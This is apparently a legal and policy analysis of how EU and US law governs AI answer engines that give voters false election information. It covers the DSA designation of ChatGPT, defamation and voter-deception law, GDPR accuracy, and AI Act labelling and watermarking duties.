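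A second document, the European Board on Digital Services' *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators* (2025), is for the national regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, that enforce the DSA alongside the Commission. The toolkit came out on February 21, 2025, two days before a German parliamentary election. Concern about foreign interference in Romania's elections was still high, and twelve countries had recently written to the Commission asking it to act, as Stieffatre reports in *European Commission publishes “toolbox” against online electoral interference*.

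The toolkit does not bind providers and, according to its disclaimer, does not represent the Commission's official position. But coordinators have used it to organise meetings with companies before a vote and to collect information about the companies' election measures. Democracy Reporting International describes roundtables and stress tests that Germany's coordinator ran for the 2025 election. By late September 2026 the European Commission had published a second edition, with more on assessing risks and responding to incidents. The toolkit is mostly meant for dealing with designated services, so OpenAI can expect invitations to such meetings that a smaller rival may never get.

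### The designation of ChatGPT

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE). It was the first generative AI service in the category, which had until then contained only Google Search and Bing. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. That is more than the 119 million users declared for Bing but far fewer than the 364 million declared for Google Search.

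The Commission acted slowly. OpenAI's earlier figure of 120.4 million, published in October 2025, was already well over twice the threshold. In February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told members of the European Parliament that she hoped to finish the procedure by the end of March, as Stieffatre reports in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. The procedure took five months longer than that. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so its first election duty under these rules will come roughly fourteen months after the company's announcement. The Commission will supervise OpenAI together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin.

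Part of the delay was probably due to the legal question of whether a service that writes its own answers returns results, as the DSA requires of a search engine. Article 3(j) defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format".

The case for treating answer engines as search engines under the DSA is fairly strong. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that finding and delivering information from across the web is the same task whether the user gets ten links or one paragraph. It also cites recital 119 of the AI Act, which explains how that law fits with the DSA. The recital describes a chatbot that searches websites, combines the results with its existing knowledge and produces a single output, and it treats such a system as one that can be used to provide a search engine. Recitals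 don't create obligations, but this one is good evidence of what EU legislators intended.

One serious objection is that the DSA elsewhere describes a search engine's users as people who see information the service has indexed, and a language model's memory is not an index in the usual sense. Lorente and Gardhouse answer that the DSA's definition of a search engine doesn't mention indexing. They add that incomplete coverage can't disqualify a service, since Google indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

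The other objection is harder to answer. A search engine has to be an intermediary, which suggests a company that passes on other people's information, but ChatGPT composes its own text. The DSA recognises three types of intermediary service, which transmit, cache or host information, but doesn't state which type a search engine is. Lorente and Gardhouse classify both Google and ChatGPT as hosting services because both store what users type. That may satisfy the definition, but it is a slightly odd basis for regulating election answers, since the stored questions aren't what misleads voters.

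The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* briefly describes ChatGPT as a system that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and concludes that this "hybrid service" qualifies as a search engine. As of February 2026, no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI, according to Verfassungsblog. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando have both challenged their own designations in court. OpenAI could do the same, but it did not sound eager to. It told PYMNTS, in *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" and that it was preparing to comply.

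### Whether the duty covers the conversation

OpenAI's statement was about "ChatGPT search", which is only part of ChatGPT. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses its search function for 46% of queries.

Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stan (2026) illustrates a narrow reading in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user goes on to discuss with it whom to vote for. On this reading, the law would cover facts about the election but leave out much of the persuasion.

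The line between answers that use a web search and answers that don't would be hard to draw in practice. A long conversation like Adam Johnson's could easily mix the two, and the user may not notice which is which. De la Fuente's test suggested that the answers given without a search are the more worrying ones, and a regulator that looked only at searched answers would miss them.

Article 34 covers risks from a service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could still count as one. The Commission's announcement also mentions powers to investigate "any related system". But they acknowledge a contrary precedent, in which the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and left out its messaging.

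The broad reading seems better for elections because the choice of whether to search the web is part of how ChatGPT's search function works. If ChatGPT fails to search when a question about a registration deadline requires it, that is a fault in the search function, and OpenAI should have to assess it even though the answer was produced without a search. This argument would extend the duty to factual questions answered without a search. It is weaker for a long conversation about values and parties, where a search might not have helped.

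Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and can share, raise a similar problem. A campaign could publish one that promotes its candidate. Lorente and Gardhouse consider this feature closer to a platform than to a search engine, and they want OpenAI to assess both the search and platform features of the service. The Commission has not publicly settled any of these questions, but OpenAI's first risk assessment will show which interpretation the company has chosen.

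### What the label means for safe harbour

Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine rather than a platform might also affect OpenAI's liability for what the chatbot writes. Stan argues that the platform label would have helped the company, because platform law is built on safe harbour, and applying it to ChatGPT would have implied that the model's output came from someone else.

That probably overstates the label's importance. Under the DSA, the protection depends on what a service does with information that others supply, and designation does not affect it. ChatGPT's own sentences would not have counted as information supplied by users even if it had been designated a platform.

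The search engine label does not clearly remove the protection either. During the negotiations over the DSA, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to list search engines separately and give them the safe harbour for caching. The final law contains no such provision, and scholars still disagree about which category search engines belong to. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that search engines are hosting services, OpenAI could claim protection for material that users store with it, such as their prompts and custom GPTs, but it is hard to see how that protection would cover a polling date that the model wrote.

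A provider's duty to assess and reduce the risk that its service misleads voters doesn't depend on whether it is liable for a particular statement.

### Which answer engines the duty reaches

An AI feature can also fall under the duty because it is part of a service the Commission has already designated. The Commission took this view of large AI models in October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. A Commission source told Stieffatre that ChatGPT would have been classified differently if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The table applies this approach to the main engines after the August designations.

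| Answer engine | Position under the DSA's extra duties |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Designated; coverage of answers without a web search is unsettled |
| Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | Covered as parts of Google Search |
| Copilot answers in Bing | Covered as part of Bing |
| Grok inside X | Covered as part of X |
| Meta AI inside Facebook and Instagram | Covered as part of those platforms |
| Meta AI inside WhatsApp | Doubtful, because the Commission designated WhatsApp for its Channels feature |
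| Claude, Perplexity and DeepSeek | Not designated |
| Separate Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI apps | Not designated |

This produces strange results. A German voter who asks Grok about postal voting inside X is using a service with election duties, but loses that protection by asking the same question in the separate Grok app. Google has to assess the risks of AI Mode but apparently not those of the Gemini app.

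The threshold also does not depend on accuracy. Claude did much worse than ChatGPT on voting questions in the Dewey Square study, yet in Europe only ChatGPT has the duty. The threshold is still defensible, because a mistake by an engine with 159 million users can reach far more voters. Compliance is also expensive, and could drive a small company out of the market or out of Europe. Verfassungsblog cites estimates for a single large platform that range from $150 million to €260 million a year.

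Undesignated engines that count as search engines have lighter general obligations under the DSA, as ChatGPT did before August, and the Commission suggests that they use its election guidelines as inspiration. More designations may follow. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* advises any service with web search and a large European audience to start a risk assessment now, since four months is a short time to build one from nothing.

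### What the Commission has done about Bing and Grok

The Commission began asking about AI answers well before it designated ChatGPT. In March 2024 it sent requests for information to Bing, Google Search and six large platforms, including X, Facebook and TikTok. It asked how they were handling the risks of generative AI, such as false answers and deepfakes that could mislead voters.

The Commission was not satisfied with Microsoft's reply about Bing. In May 2024, three weeks before the European Parliament election, it sent the company a legally binding request for internal documents about Copilot in Bing and an image generator. The Commission said it suspected that Bing might have breached the DSA, and it threatened fines if Microsoft missed the May 27 deadline. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had published their findings about Bing Chat's election errors in 2023.

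Nothing public seems to have come of it. PPC Land's summary of the enforcement record up to August 2026 lists fines against X, Temu and AliExpress and preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, but no case against Bing. Microsoft's documents may have resolved the Commission's concerns, or the Commission may have had more urgent cases. Voters and researchers can't tell, which is a problem in a system meant to make companies disclose what they do. Quaritsch's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* finds similar gaps across recent European elections, where a lack of transparency has made it hard to judge whether platforms' measures worked.

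On January 26, 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts people see. PPC Land connects the Grok part with child safety, and false election answers do not appear to be among the investigation's announced subjects. The Commission's older case against X, opened in December 2023, covers risks to elections, but it is about how X deals with manipulation on the network.

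The Grok investigation could still matter for elections because it examines whether a provider properly assessed an AI feature inside a designated service, and the same DSA articles govern election risks. If the Commission finds that X should have done more before releasing Grok to its users, Google and Microsoft would have to take that finding into account. So far, no public DSA decision has penalised a provider for an answer engine's responses to voters.

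### The guidance still to come

The Commission has also promised guidance specifically on AI in elections as part of the European Democracy Shield, a programme of roughly 50 action points from November 2025. Most of the programme consists of voluntary coordination and further guidance. Quaritsch (2025) sees a clear mismatch between its rhetoric and the small scale of its proposals, though some could usefully add to existing rules.

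Work on the AI guidance started in April 2026 with a closed meeting of invited groups, according to *Digital platforms called to chip in on EU pledges on AI usage* (Bertuzzi, 2026). National election officials were due to discuss the guidance in June, according to *EU Democracy Shield targets AI, disinformation, political safety in pivotal meetings* (The Brussels Times). In August, the European Commission's *Democracy and electoral rights* page still listed it as a planned action.

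Even when it appears, it may not change much for answer engines. Bertuzzi reports that the aim is to get voluntary commitments from political actors, such as parties that use AI in their campaigns. Providers' main source of advice would remain the 2024 guidelines, which the Commission wrote when the only designated search engines were Google Search and Bing. The Commission can revise them at any time. A good start would be to define an inaccurate election answer and set a minimum standard for testing in each official language.

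## Duties to give accurate answers

Regulators can penalise a provider under the Digital Services Act for managing election risks badly, but neither it nor any other general law in the United States or the European Union makes an answer unlawful merely because it is false. Anyone who wants to hold a provider responsible for a false answer has to use a law that also requires something else, such as an intent to deceive or damage to somebody's reputation.

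Suppose a voter asks an answer engine for the last day to register and gets October 20, when the deadline is October 5. The voter tries to register on October 12, is too late, and can't vote in November. Most of the available laws would not help this voter, though they do more for a candidate whom an engine falsely accuses of a crime.

### Laws against deceiving voters

Many American states punish people who mislead voters about when, where or how to vote. Legislators wrote these laws mostly with fake flyers and robocalls in mind, and to target people who lie on purpose.

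In the 60 days before an election, section 211B.075 of the Minnesota Statutes makes it a crime to send, by any means, information that the sender "knows to be materially false" and "intends to impede or prevent another person from exercising the right to vote". An injured voter can also sue.

Section 24.2-1005.1 of the Virginia Code also requires both knowledge and intent. It bans giving a registered voter "false information, knowing the same to be false, intended to impede the voter". The ban covers only a short list of subjects, such as the election date and the polling place. The list doesn't include registration deadlines, and the ban doesn't cover false information given to people who still need to register.

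Section 29-4 of the Illinois Election Code punishes anyone who "by force, intimidation, threat, deception or forgery, knowingly prevents" another person from registering or voting. This provision fits the October 20 answer better because it covers registration and doesn't mention a separate intent, but a prosecutor would have to show that the answer stopped someone from registering or voting.

The provider would probably not be liable under any of the three laws. The answer was false and a company can usually count as a "person", but nobody at the company chose October 20 or knew that the engine had given that date. A language model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to find the knowledge and intent among the provider's staff.

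By contrast, someone who plants a false deadline on a website so that answer engines will repeat it has the required intent. Minnesota's law covers anyone who causes false information to reach voters "by any means".

France has a much faster procedure with a similar limit. Since 2018, judges have had 48 hours to rule on requests made in the three months before a national vote to stop false claims that could distort it. But the Constitutional Council has limited this to claims spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. An engine's answers are automated and may reach many people, but an honest mistake by its provider isn't deliberate.

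### What changes after a warning

These intent requirements don't cover an engine's first wrong answer if the provider didn't know it was false. The usual argument is that the provider can't claim ignorance once it has been told of the error. If the state's election office emails the company on October 1 to say that the engine is wrongly giving the date as October 20, and includes the right date, the company knows the answer is false if the engine is still giving it a week later. Election officials complained about Grok in much this way in 2024.

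The reply is stronger as evidence of knowledge than of intent. Ignoring an email may be careless, or even callous, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted to keep people from voting. A prosecutor could argue that people intend whatever they know is practically certain to result from their conduct. American tort law often defines intent that way, but many criminal codes distinguish knowing about a result from wanting it. Illinois's law is the most promising here because it requires only that someone knowingly prevent a person from voting, though the term "deception" may still require intent.

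The warning also has to be specific. A provider that finds errors in 5% of its test answers knows that its engine makes mistakes, but not that a particular voter's answer is wrong. If this general knowledge were enough, companies would have a good reason to stop testing. A warning that gives the question, the wrong answer and the correct date avoids this problem. It should go to someone who can fix the answer.

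A legislature could close most of the remaining gap by requiring providers to correct a specific voting error within, say, 48 hours of an official notice, regardless of intent. Such a law would have to comply with the constitutional limits on punishing false speech, which a later section covers.

### Consumer protection

A company can violate consumer-protection law without intending to deceive anyone. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban by asking whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. States have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce.

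These enforcers usually pursue a company's claims about its product rather than a single wrong output. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patient records. The company had advertised that the tool's rate of severe hallucinations (invented statements) was below one in 100,000, and the state alleged that this figure was probably false. Pieces denied wrongdoing and agreed to disclose more about its product's accuracy.

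A provider that advertised its engine as a reliable source of registration deadlines, while its own tests showed that one in ten was wrong, would be an obvious target for a similar case. A case based on one October 20 answer would be weak if the engine tells users to check important facts. But a small-print warning might not protect a provider whose advertising gave the opposite impression, because the FTC looks at a claim as a whole.

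The voter in the example would have more trouble suing than the state would. Many state laws let consumers sue only if they have lost money or property, and someone who used a free chatbot and missed an election has lost neither. A paying subscriber might recover part of the fee.

European law has a similar gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading information that affects a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something, and voting isn't one. A new EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, and it doesn't require proof of fault. But people can claim compensation under it only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost vote.

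### Negligence

A negligence claim requires carelessness rather than intent. The voter would have to show that the provider owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused harm that the law compensates.

Carelessness may be the easiest part to prove. If official data on deadlines was available and the engine answered from memory instead of searching, a jury could well find that unreasonable. But Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the judge in Walters v. OpenAI, a 2025 defamation case, refused to treat a model's tendency to hallucinate as enough to make its maker liable for every hallucination. Goldman also worries about judging AI companies by industry standards, because the parties could spend a great deal arguing over what the standards are.

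The duty of care is harder to establish. American courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for wrong information, even when it injures people. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. An answer engine differs because the provider's own system writes the text in reply to one person. A court might find a duty to the voter for that reason, but doing so would extend existing law.

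The voter's harm is also unusual. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Courts know how to set damages for an injury like that. They have sometimes awarded damages for a lost vote too, as in the 1703 English case Ashby v. White, but the defendant there was an official who had refused to let a qualified man vote, a power that a software company doesn't have.

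### False claims about candidates in American courts

Defamation law covers false statements that harm someone's reputation, such as a false claim that a candidate has a criminal record. It doesn't cover a wrong deadline, because that harms nobody's reputation. A candidate who sues must show that the claim was false, harmed the candidate's reputation and reached at least one other person. As a public figure, the candidate must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

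OpenAI won the best-known American AI defamation case. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about gun rights, and it invented an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host. Walters sued OpenAI that June (Lambert, *Defamation in the AI Age*). In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). The court held that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not proved OpenAI was at fault, and that he had no right to damages.

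The first of those grounds relied heavily on warnings. Riehl had seen several disclaimers, and ChatGPT had first replied that it could not open the link. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false and never published it. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that Riehl also admitted to not having believed it. Few voters are as well placed to check an answer as Riehl, a journalist who had the real lawsuit at hand.

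An essay by the think tank AEI (2025) welcomes the ruling because it encourages companies both to warn users and to work on reducing errors. That may be too generous, because a company that can win in court with nearly free warnings has less reason to pay for expensive improvements in accuracy.

By contrast, two rulings in 2026 favored the plaintiffs, although both only allowed a case to continue. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false claims of sexual assault and a criminal record. Google argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case.

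Starbuck's complaint relies heavily on warnings to Google. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the first of the 22 statements appeared on August 14. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court distinguished this from *Walters*, where the plaintiff presented no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer would probably be false. The court had not seen the letters, but found it possible that they had identified the same false claims and that the responsible staff had done nothing. Starbuck will have to prove this later and show that the people responsible for the output had the necessary state of mind.

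The court was lenient because it had to assume at this stage that Starbuck's allegations were true. It even accepted, for now, that Google's AI had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, a figure the AI itself had generated. Language models readily invent such numbers, so the figure is poor evidence. Google had also agreed, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory. The court did not decide what effect Google's disclaimers had, because it had no record of which users saw them.

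Google's AI Overviews described James Keene, an author and former FBI informant, as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google relied on Walters, but in September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois found a basic Google search "wholly distinct" from asking a chatbot to produce a piece of work, Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports. An ordinary person who searches wants facts and has little reason to doubt a summary that cites Wikipedia, as this one did, though the Wikipedia page did not contain the claim. On this reasoning, a voter who googles a candidate's name is closer to Keene's case, while one who questions a chatbot for hours after several warnings is closer to Walters's.

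The parties in Keene disagree about whether a disclaimer appeared, and the judge left that question for later too. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes an amended complaint, filed in October, in which Keene alleges that Google privately apologised but failed to take reasonable steps to correct its AI over seventeen months. If Keene can prove that, it would be good evidence that Google knew about a repeated error.

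By late 2025 no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. Meta had settled an earlier suit by Starbuck that August and hired him as an adviser on political bias. During that dispute, Starbuck warned that "lies from Meta's AI could flip votes that decide the election", Fortune reports. Defamation law would be slow to prevent this. The suit against Google took nine months to get past the first motion and the Walters case took almost two years, so a candidate who sued in September would still be waiting long after the vote.

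### Quicker orders from German courts

German courts have moved faster, partly because the cases so far have sought orders to stop a statement rather than damages. On August 6, 2025, Grok's account on X posted that Campact, a campaigning organisation, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money. Seven weeks later Hamburg's regional court, LG Hamburg (2025), banned the claim without a hearing and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each further breach.

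The court did not treat Grok's operator any more leniently because a machine had written the post. It reasoned that users would give the claim extra weight because Grok describes its statements as based on facts. It also held that the operator had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on its account. The operator had a chance to respond but offered nothing to show that the claim was true, so the court did not have to consider a serious defence.

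In January 2026 Google's AI Overviews linked a publishing house to subscription scams and to dubious companies with which it had no connection. In May Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), banned most of the statements. It held that the overview was Google's own statement because the AI had organised and assessed the material, described it in its own words, and drawn connections that no linked page contained. Google was therefore directly responsible and could not use the safe harbour for hosting other people's content. Under German law, the publisher did not need to prove fault to get an order.

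Google argued that people know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that being able to check does not excuse a false statement, and that the overview gave readers no reason to doubt it. The court also said the feature would lose much of its value if users had to verify everything themselves.

The Munich case also shows how easily a warning can go unheeded. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and directed them to an online form. They used the form, but a similar overview appeared on February 10, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The court said that a duty to check might begin only after a warning, but that Google had received one and had not compared its overview with the source pages.

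Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* argues that German courts are converging, because courts in Frankfurt and Hamm have accepted similar liability under competition law. The courts do seem to be moving in that direction, but the matter isn't settled. Google plans to appeal the Munich ruling and says it concerns "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

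A German candidate falsely accused in August could plausibly get an order before a late September election, but many voters would already have read the accusation. Such orders would not help with wrong polling dates, because only a person or organisation whose own rights a statement violates can ask for one.

### The accuracy principle in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer than any of these laws to a general duty of accuracy. Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and a company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Personal data means information about a living individual, so the duty covers a claim that a candidate has a conviction but not a registration deadline. The GDPR does not protect political parties or companies, which is why the Munich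 court refused to apply it to the publisher.

A person can demand a correction without showing that the company knew about the error, and the company normally has a month to reply. A regulator can fine a company that breaches the accuracy principle up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but only if the breach was intentional or negligent.

How accuracy duties apply to language models remains unclear. In April 2024 noyb, a Vienna privacy group, complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all other information about that person. The complaint went to Ireland's regulator in September 2024 and was still open in March 2025.

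That month noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual, that he had murdered two of his sons, and had mixed the story with true details about his family. OpenAI answered that the error came from an older version of ChatGPT that could not search the web. noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model even if users no longer saw it. It also argued that a disclaimer could not make up for inaccurate data. In May 2024, the EU data protection regulators' task force on ChatGPT had similarly concluded that warning users was helpful but did not satisfy the accuracy principle.

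Blocking a name might end a dispute with a private individual, but it would be a bad remedy for a candidate. Starbuck said that Meta had "blacklisted" his name and that this did not solve the problem, because the name still came up in news stories and users could ask follow-up questions. An effective block would hide the candidate from every voter who asked, while rivals remained visible. Web search and a prompt correction are better for a candidate, provided the engine uses the corrected page.

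### How the routes compare

Only some of these routes are open to the voter who was given the wrong deadline. Those in the last three rows of the table protect people or organisations that an answer describes.

| Route | Who owes the duty | Mental state | Who can sue | Remedy | Time to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State voter-deception laws | Anyone who gives voters false voting information | Knowledge, usually with intent to stop someone voting | Prosecutors; in Minnesota, injured voters too | Criminal penalties; in Minnesota, court orders and damages too | No known judgment against an answer engine |
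| US consumer protection | Businesses | None for basic deception | FTC and state attorneys general; often consumers who lost money | Orders to stop, refunds, penalties | Often a year or more |
| Negligence | The provider, if a court recognises a duty | Carelessness | The injured person | Damages | Often two years or more |
| US defamation | Whoever publishes the claim | Actual malice, if the victim is a candidate | The candidate | Mainly damages | Almost two years in Walters |
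| German personality rights | Whoever makes the claim or adopts it | None for an order to stop | The person or organisation described | Order to stop, with fines for further breaches | Seven weeks after the post in Hamburg; under four months after the warning in Munich |
| GDPR accuracy | The company that decides how and why to use the data | None for a correction; negligence or intent for a fine | The individual described, in court or through a regulator | Correction, erasure, damages, fines | One month for the company's reply; a regulator may take years |

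## Duties to label AI output and show sources

The law rarely offers a remedy to a voter who is given a wrong deadline, so the best protection is to check the answer before relying on it. A duty to disclose provenance could help, but "provenance" can mean either the origin of the text (a machine wrote it) or the origin of the claim (for example, the October 5 deadline comes from a particular page on the state election office's website).

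Nearly all the law on provenance concerns whether AI generated a text, which ChatGPT's users already know. A voter checking a deadline needs to see the page the date came from, but none of the binding rules below requires the provider to show it. The closest European provision is a non-binding recommendation on visible sources in the Commission's 2024 election guidelines.

### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

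Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It has no user threshold, so it covers Claude and Perplexity as well as ChatGPT, and it applies all year. Of its four duties, the first two fall on providers and the others on "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system for more than personal purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets each duty, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

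Under Article 50(1), a provider must design any system that interacts directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI. An exception applies where this is obvious, but the Commission wants it limited to cases where the average user has almost no doubt. The Commission also rules out the exception for services open to a general public that includes children, older people and others who may find the interaction less obvious, so a general answer engine such as ChatGPT needs a notice.

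One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not. The Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings, such as financial, legal and health advice. Voting is not among its examples, but the list is not exhaustive, and a regulator could reasonably argue that it should include questions about voter registration deadlines.

A plain list of search results falls outside Article 50(1), because the Commission excludes search that retrieves information without generating or changing content. Article 50(1) probably covers an AI summary above those results, since the summary answers the query with new text, and a single prompt and reply can count as an interaction.

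Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make the output detectable as AI-made. It exempts help with standard editing, changes that don't substantially alter the user's input, and some uses in law enforcement. The Commission counts a summary as a substantial change, so an engine that condenses an election office's page has to mark the result. It counts an AI translation as a minor alteration, so a Spanish version of that page would need no mark, even though translation can also introduce errors.

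The Commission also leaves very short strings, such as single words, out of the marking duty, so a reply consisting only of "October 5" would probably need no mark. The Commission does not require providers to keep a full record of where content came from, although it accepts such records as one way to comply.

Article 50(3) covers emotion recognition and the sorting of people by biometric data, which have little to do with election answers.

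Article 50(4) requires visible labels on two kinds of content. The first is deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video of real people, places or events. A campaign that posts an AI-made video of an election official announcing the wrong voting date has to label it. The duty is lighter for obviously satirical or artistic works.

The second kind is text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Elections are clearly a matter of public interest, but an answer to one voter isn't "published". The Commission's example of text outside the duty is a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. An answer to a voter's question about an election deadline, given in a private chat, falls outside the duty for the same reason.

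That reasoning is less convincing for search summaries. The Commission counts text as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, at the same time or one after another. If thousands of people in one city type the same question and get the same paragraph, the paragraph comes close to meeting that test. The search company would then be a deployer as well as a provider, and would have to label the summary visibly. Google might reply that its software generates each summary separately.

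Different rules apply when someone else publishes a chatbot's answer. A local news site that pastes ChatGPT's explanation into an article has to label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking, not just a spell-check. The Commission's reading of Article 50 addresses accuracy only here, and this protects the site's readers but not the voter who asked the chatbot.

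### When the duties began and who enforces them

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly to give companies more time. Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to meet the marking duty, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The extension did not cover the duties to tell users they are dealing with an AI and to label deepfakes and published text. Text that a system wrote before August 2 also needs a label if somebody publishes it after that date.

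The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is whichever is lower. Anyone, including a voter, can complain to a regulator.

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the big answer engines will mainly answer to the European Commission. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For a system that is a very large search engine, or part of one, oversight starts with the risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI's labelling may therefore first appear in the same documents as its election risks.

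### How marking works, and why it fails on short answers

Article 50(2) does not name a marking technique. That detail is in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts finished in June 2026. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part for providers. Neither SpaceXAI nor Perplexity appears on the Commission's list. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the law and can expect more questions about how they do so.

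*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires two layers of marking for images. The first is metadata, a note inside the file that records that AI made or changed the picture, with a digital signature that exposes tampering. Metadata is easy to read but also easy to lose, for example when someone takes a screenshot. The second is an invisible watermark in the picture itself. An image has so many pixels that software can slightly change many of them without anyone noticing, and a detector can still find the pattern after some cropping or compression.

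Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is the only option. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and often has several plausible ones to choose from. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) describes a method in which a hidden rule splits the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens at every step, and the software makes the model more likely to choose favoured ones. A detector that has the rule counts the favoured tokens in a text.

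Suppose half the tokens in ordinary text are favoured by chance, and the watermark raises the share to 70%. A 200-token answer then has about 140 favoured tokens. Unmarked text of that length would reach 140 less than once in ten million tries, so the count is strong evidence of a watermark. A 20-token answer has about 14, which unmarked text would reach about once in 17 tries. Flagging every such text would mislabel a lot of human writing as AI output.

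Watermarking is also poorly suited to deadlines. The method favours some words over others when several are acceptable, but if the deadline is October 5, only one number is right, and favouring another could change the date. More generally, the first draft of the code warned in December 2025 that marking very short texts would reduce their quality (European Commission, 2025).

The final code exempts "very short text" and requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) interprets this to mean that text under 200 tokens needs no watermark. That exemption is much wider than the one in the Commission's guidelines, which covers single words. Article 50(2) seems to cover an 80-word explanation of how to register to vote, yet a company can leave it unmarked and still follow the code.

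Even for longer answers, providers may offer the text detector only to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because its results are less reliable. Detectors don't have to work across companies until February 2, 2027.

The table applies these rules to a few ways in which AI-written election information might reach an EU voter.

| Output | Notice that it is an AI | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
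|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot replies "October 5" | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A chatbot explains the deadline in 80 words | Yes | Yes under Article 50(2), but apparently not under the code | No |
| A chatbot explains it in 400 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| A news site posts those 400 words unchecked | No, unless the site has its own chatbot | Yes, from the chatbot's provider | Yes, from the site |
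| A campaign posts a fake video of an official giving the date | No | Yes, from the video tool's provider | Yes, from the campaign |

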